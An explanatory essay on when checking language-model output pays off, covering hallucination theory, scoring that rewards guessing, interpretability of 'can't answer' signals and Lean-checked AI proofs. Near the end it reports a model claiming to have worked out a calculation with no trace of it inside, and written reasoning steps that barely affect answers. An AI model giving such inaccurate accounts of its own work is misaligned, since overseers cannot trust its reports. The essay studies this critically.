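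The figures apply only if the person who saves the time also bears the loss from an error. A lawyer who files an invented citation may harm a client and lose far more than five hours. If an unnoticed error loses 3,000 minutes instead of 300, an unchecked draft loses 20 minutes on average even at an error rate of 2 per cent, while a checked one still saves about 15. As models improve, people are therefore tempted to stop checking in just the cases where a rare error does serious harm.

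How long a check takes also depends on the kind of error. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to look up. In a similar example Eisenstadt gave Last Word on Nothing, ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds" for a study that had found only a correlation. She said an editor would have to read the whole study to catch the error. Someone who had to read all 50 pages of the pension paper to check ChatGPT's summary would have saved little or no time by asking for it.

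An average error rate can also hide the drafts that need checking. Suppose one draft in ten is difficult, with an error rate of 20 per cent, and the rest have no errors. The overall rate is then 2 per cent, and a user who goes by it will stop checking. But the user loses an average of 20 minutes on each difficult draft that goes unchecked, and would gain an average of 11 if someone checked it. A user who has stopped checking cannot tell which drafts these are until an error causes damage.

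## Factual questions and mathematical proofs as tests

Users could check far fewer answers if a model marked the ones it was likely to get wrong. Wierda's argument implies that no model can do this reliably, because a process that runs on token statistics cannot tell right continuations from wrong ones by their meaning. He also infers that guessing the outcome of a chain of reasoning from word fragments will not really work, and that scaling will not change this. Short factual questions test the first inference. Mathematical proofs are a good test of the second, because a computer can check a proof line by line.

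### Why rare facts go wrong

Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

A model can learn spelling because millions of sentences share the same patterns. A person's name and career don't indicate their birthday, so the model can get the date only from a text that states it. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to sorting pet photographs by the animal's birthday instead of its species, which no program could learn to do, however many photographs it had.

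The paper derives a minimum error rate by comparing two tasks, writing statements and sorting them into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used to sort statements by counting those it gives a probability above a certain threshold as valid. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would therefore sort well. But no model can reliably sort statements about birthdays that its training text never mentioned, so it must also write falsehoods, at roughly twice the rate of its sorting mistakes.

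For facts without a pattern, the minimum depends on how many of them the training text mentions only once. Suppose the text contains N statements of birthdays, and a share s of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, s is also roughly the chance that the next such statement would be about someone new. A model that imitates the text will go on stating birthdays for people like this and get nearly all of them wrong. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, its error rate is no lower than

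s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, concerns the statements that the model rates above the threshold. It is the difference between how often they appear in the model's output and in real text. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the minimum is about 8 per cent for a million statements and 18 per cent for a hundred million.

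The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary and that the training text contains no errors. Errors in real text would tend to push the rate up. The result also depends on δ being small. The first stage of training makes it small, because a model with a large δ could lower its average penalty by rescaling its probabilities. But a model that answers "I don't know" much more often than its training text does has a large δ, and the minimum can then fall to zero. The paper's extreme case is a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates.

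*Innovation* (2026), which extends an earlier version of the theorem, separates the question of whether a well-calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the question of how often. One form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the statements missing from it.

The theorem supports Wierda's view that false statements arise without any malfunction, and it goes further than he did by showing that even a model trained only on true sentences would produce false ones. But it does not support his emphasis on tokens, because the proof does not use next-word prediction and would apply equally to a system that produced whole paragraphs at once.

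### What abstention changes

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests reward guessing. A guessed birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests therefore teach it to guess.

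The paper proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the results of two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions that each have one right answer. The last column is calculated from the others.

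| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, but its accuracy was two percentage points lower. Deducting just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would put it ahead. With a full point deducted, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. A program that never answered would score zero, so by that standard even the newer model guessed too often.

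The figures also suggest that a model can, to some extent, separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had abstained at random on 52 questions out of a hundred and answered the rest as well as o4-mini did, it would have got about 12 right. It got 22, so either it had nearly twice as many of the facts available or, more plausibly for two small models, it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

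OpenAI chose these two models to make its point, and both date from 2025, so the figures don't show how often current models err. But they do refute the idea that the proportion of true to false answers must be fixed because the same process produces both.

### How a model can register what it lacks

A language model's probabilities carry some information about how reliable its answers are. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right. Post-training made the match worse, according to measurements reproduced in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

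The network also contains more specific signals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can name, then strengthened or weakened them to see whether the output changed.

The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name it had no information about. When it was only continuing text, it gave his sport as pickleball. When it was acting as an assistant, its reply was an apology that it could find no record of him. The researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. For Michael Jordan, features linked to familiar names suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers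 artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport for him. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plainer account, gives that sport as chess.

All this happens before the software picks a token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first word of an apology has a score of 3, the name of a sport has a score of 1, and no other token is possible. At a temperature of 1, the model apologises 88 per cent of the time. If a familiar name lowers the apology's score by 4, that falls to 12 per cent. The loop is the same in both cases, but the scores now depend partly on whether the training text contained much about the person.

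The signal fails when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, which was enough to stop the model from apologizing instead of answering. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. It had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study. A familiar name is evidence that the training text contained facts about the person, though not necessarily the fact the user wants.

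Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to push the features well beyond their normal levels to change the output, and activating the "unknown name" features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Jordan. They have therefore described only part of the mechanism. But *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports similar signals, found with a different method in a model that had only learned to predict text. The same signals affected when the chat version declined to answer, so post-training seems to have used something that text prediction had already produced.

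Wierda can reply that such a signal is just more statistics and involves no grasp of meaning. He may be right, and his wording allows for this. But a user deciding which answers to check needs only a signal that correlates with correct answers.

### Reasoning and the prediction about scale

In 2025 Wierda extended his argument to reasoning models, stating in the title of his post that they do not reason. He grants that the extra "level of indirection" adds a certain depth and is sometimes powerful, though always costly, but he thinks it adds nothing that deserves to be called reasoning.

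Counting letters shows what the extra level can do. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Wierda might have predicted this error, because the model receives the word as fragments such as D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first spelled the word out, then checked each letter and counted one D. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats this as a sign that R1 is the better model for the task. The spelled-out word was still generated text, but it put the letters into the context as separate items, which the model could then use to produce its final answer.

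The theory behind the birthday example also suggests that Wierda chose the wrong case for his prediction, because errors about rare facts should persist longer than errors in reasoning as models grow. Errors in spelling and brackets disappear with scale because both follow consistent patterns, and logic has patterns too. A valid step in algebra stays valid whatever the letters stand for, so a model can apply what it learns from one proof to the next, but it can't infer one person's birthday from another's.

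By October 2026 there was strong evidence that language models had improved at reasoning. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can stay extremely focused at a point for only a very short time, so they are much calmer at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures.

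The models produced the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had a version in the proof checker Lean the next day. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI called the manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. This fits Wierda's distinction between understanding and its results, but the result here is a valid proof rather than an approximation of one.

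### The checker's share and the model's

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. According to Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lean then guarantees the formal statement, relative to the axioms and assumptions used. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but that is far less work than checking the whole proof.

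A strict checker can get reliable results from a very unreliable generator. Suppose that one proposed proof in a hundred is valid and that the checker never rejects a valid one. How far anyone can trust an accepted proof then depends on how many invalid ones get through:

| Invalid proofs the checker lets through | Accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% |

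A hurried human reader might be somewhere near the top of this table. Lean belongs at the bottom or beyond it.

Checking also stops errors from accumulating. If each of 50 steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole proof is right only 8 per cent of the time. Someone who could check only complete proofs would need about 13 attempts, or 650 steps, to get a correct one. With a check after every step, about 53 steps are enough. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes this advantage, explaining that mathematicians can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence.

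Lean can check a proof but does not find one. If a program picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of producing a particular proof of 1,000 tokens would be one in 10 to the power of 5,000, so in practice Lean would reject every attempt. The model must already score useful steps highly enough for a valid proof to turn up within a practical number of attempts. Repeated attempts also don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

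OpenAI released a set of mathematical results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, a rough success rate of 9 per cent. Of these results, 63 per cent are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

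If a proof has no formal version, experts have to check it, which is a lot of work. OpenAI tried ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Formal checking used to take even more work. Lee gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a large group of mathematicians put a proof by Peter Scholze into Lean between December 2020 and July 2022. Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and collaborators put a 145-page paper of his into Lean in about 36 hours. A proof, unlike the summary of the pension paper, can now be checked with much less work than an expert's reading would take.

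In at least one case, a model found a proof without any help from Lean. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether Lean had checked the work along the way. He replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof.

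### Whether the written steps do the work

Someone who accepts the proofs can still doubt that the model reasoned its way to them. The essay in Quanta Magazine collects evidence for this doubt. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Researchers at New York University showed that rows of dots could work in place of readable steps. In another study, 30 to 60 per cent of the steps that open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

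Kambhampati suspects that the draft only makes the model more likely to retrieve something resembling the worked solutions in its training text. He calls this "approximate retrieval", which is close to Wierda's view. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had worked out the answer, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of the calculation inside the model.

However, steps that don't appear in a model's output can affect its answer. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This looks more like a calculation that represents places and their capitals than a crude tally of words, although the researchers also found a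 shortcut alongside it.

Wierda's prediction about scale would still fail even if the written drafts were all irrelevant. He predicted that guessing at the outcome of reasoning would not work. That is a claim about results, and a published proof is a result whose steps Lean checks without reference to the draft. If the draft did not produce the proof, some other part of the model's calculation did.

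Wierda could still narrow the prediction to the effects of size alone. Kambhampati points out that mathematics and programming give developers clear training signals, because a proof is either correct or incorrect. Models trained on such signals have received more than extra text and parameters, so their proofs do not show that scaling alone would have been enough. But the narrower prediction would no longer set a limit on what language models can do. Wierda derived that limit from the fact that they produce text token by token, and the model that proved the local smoothing conjecture still worked that way.
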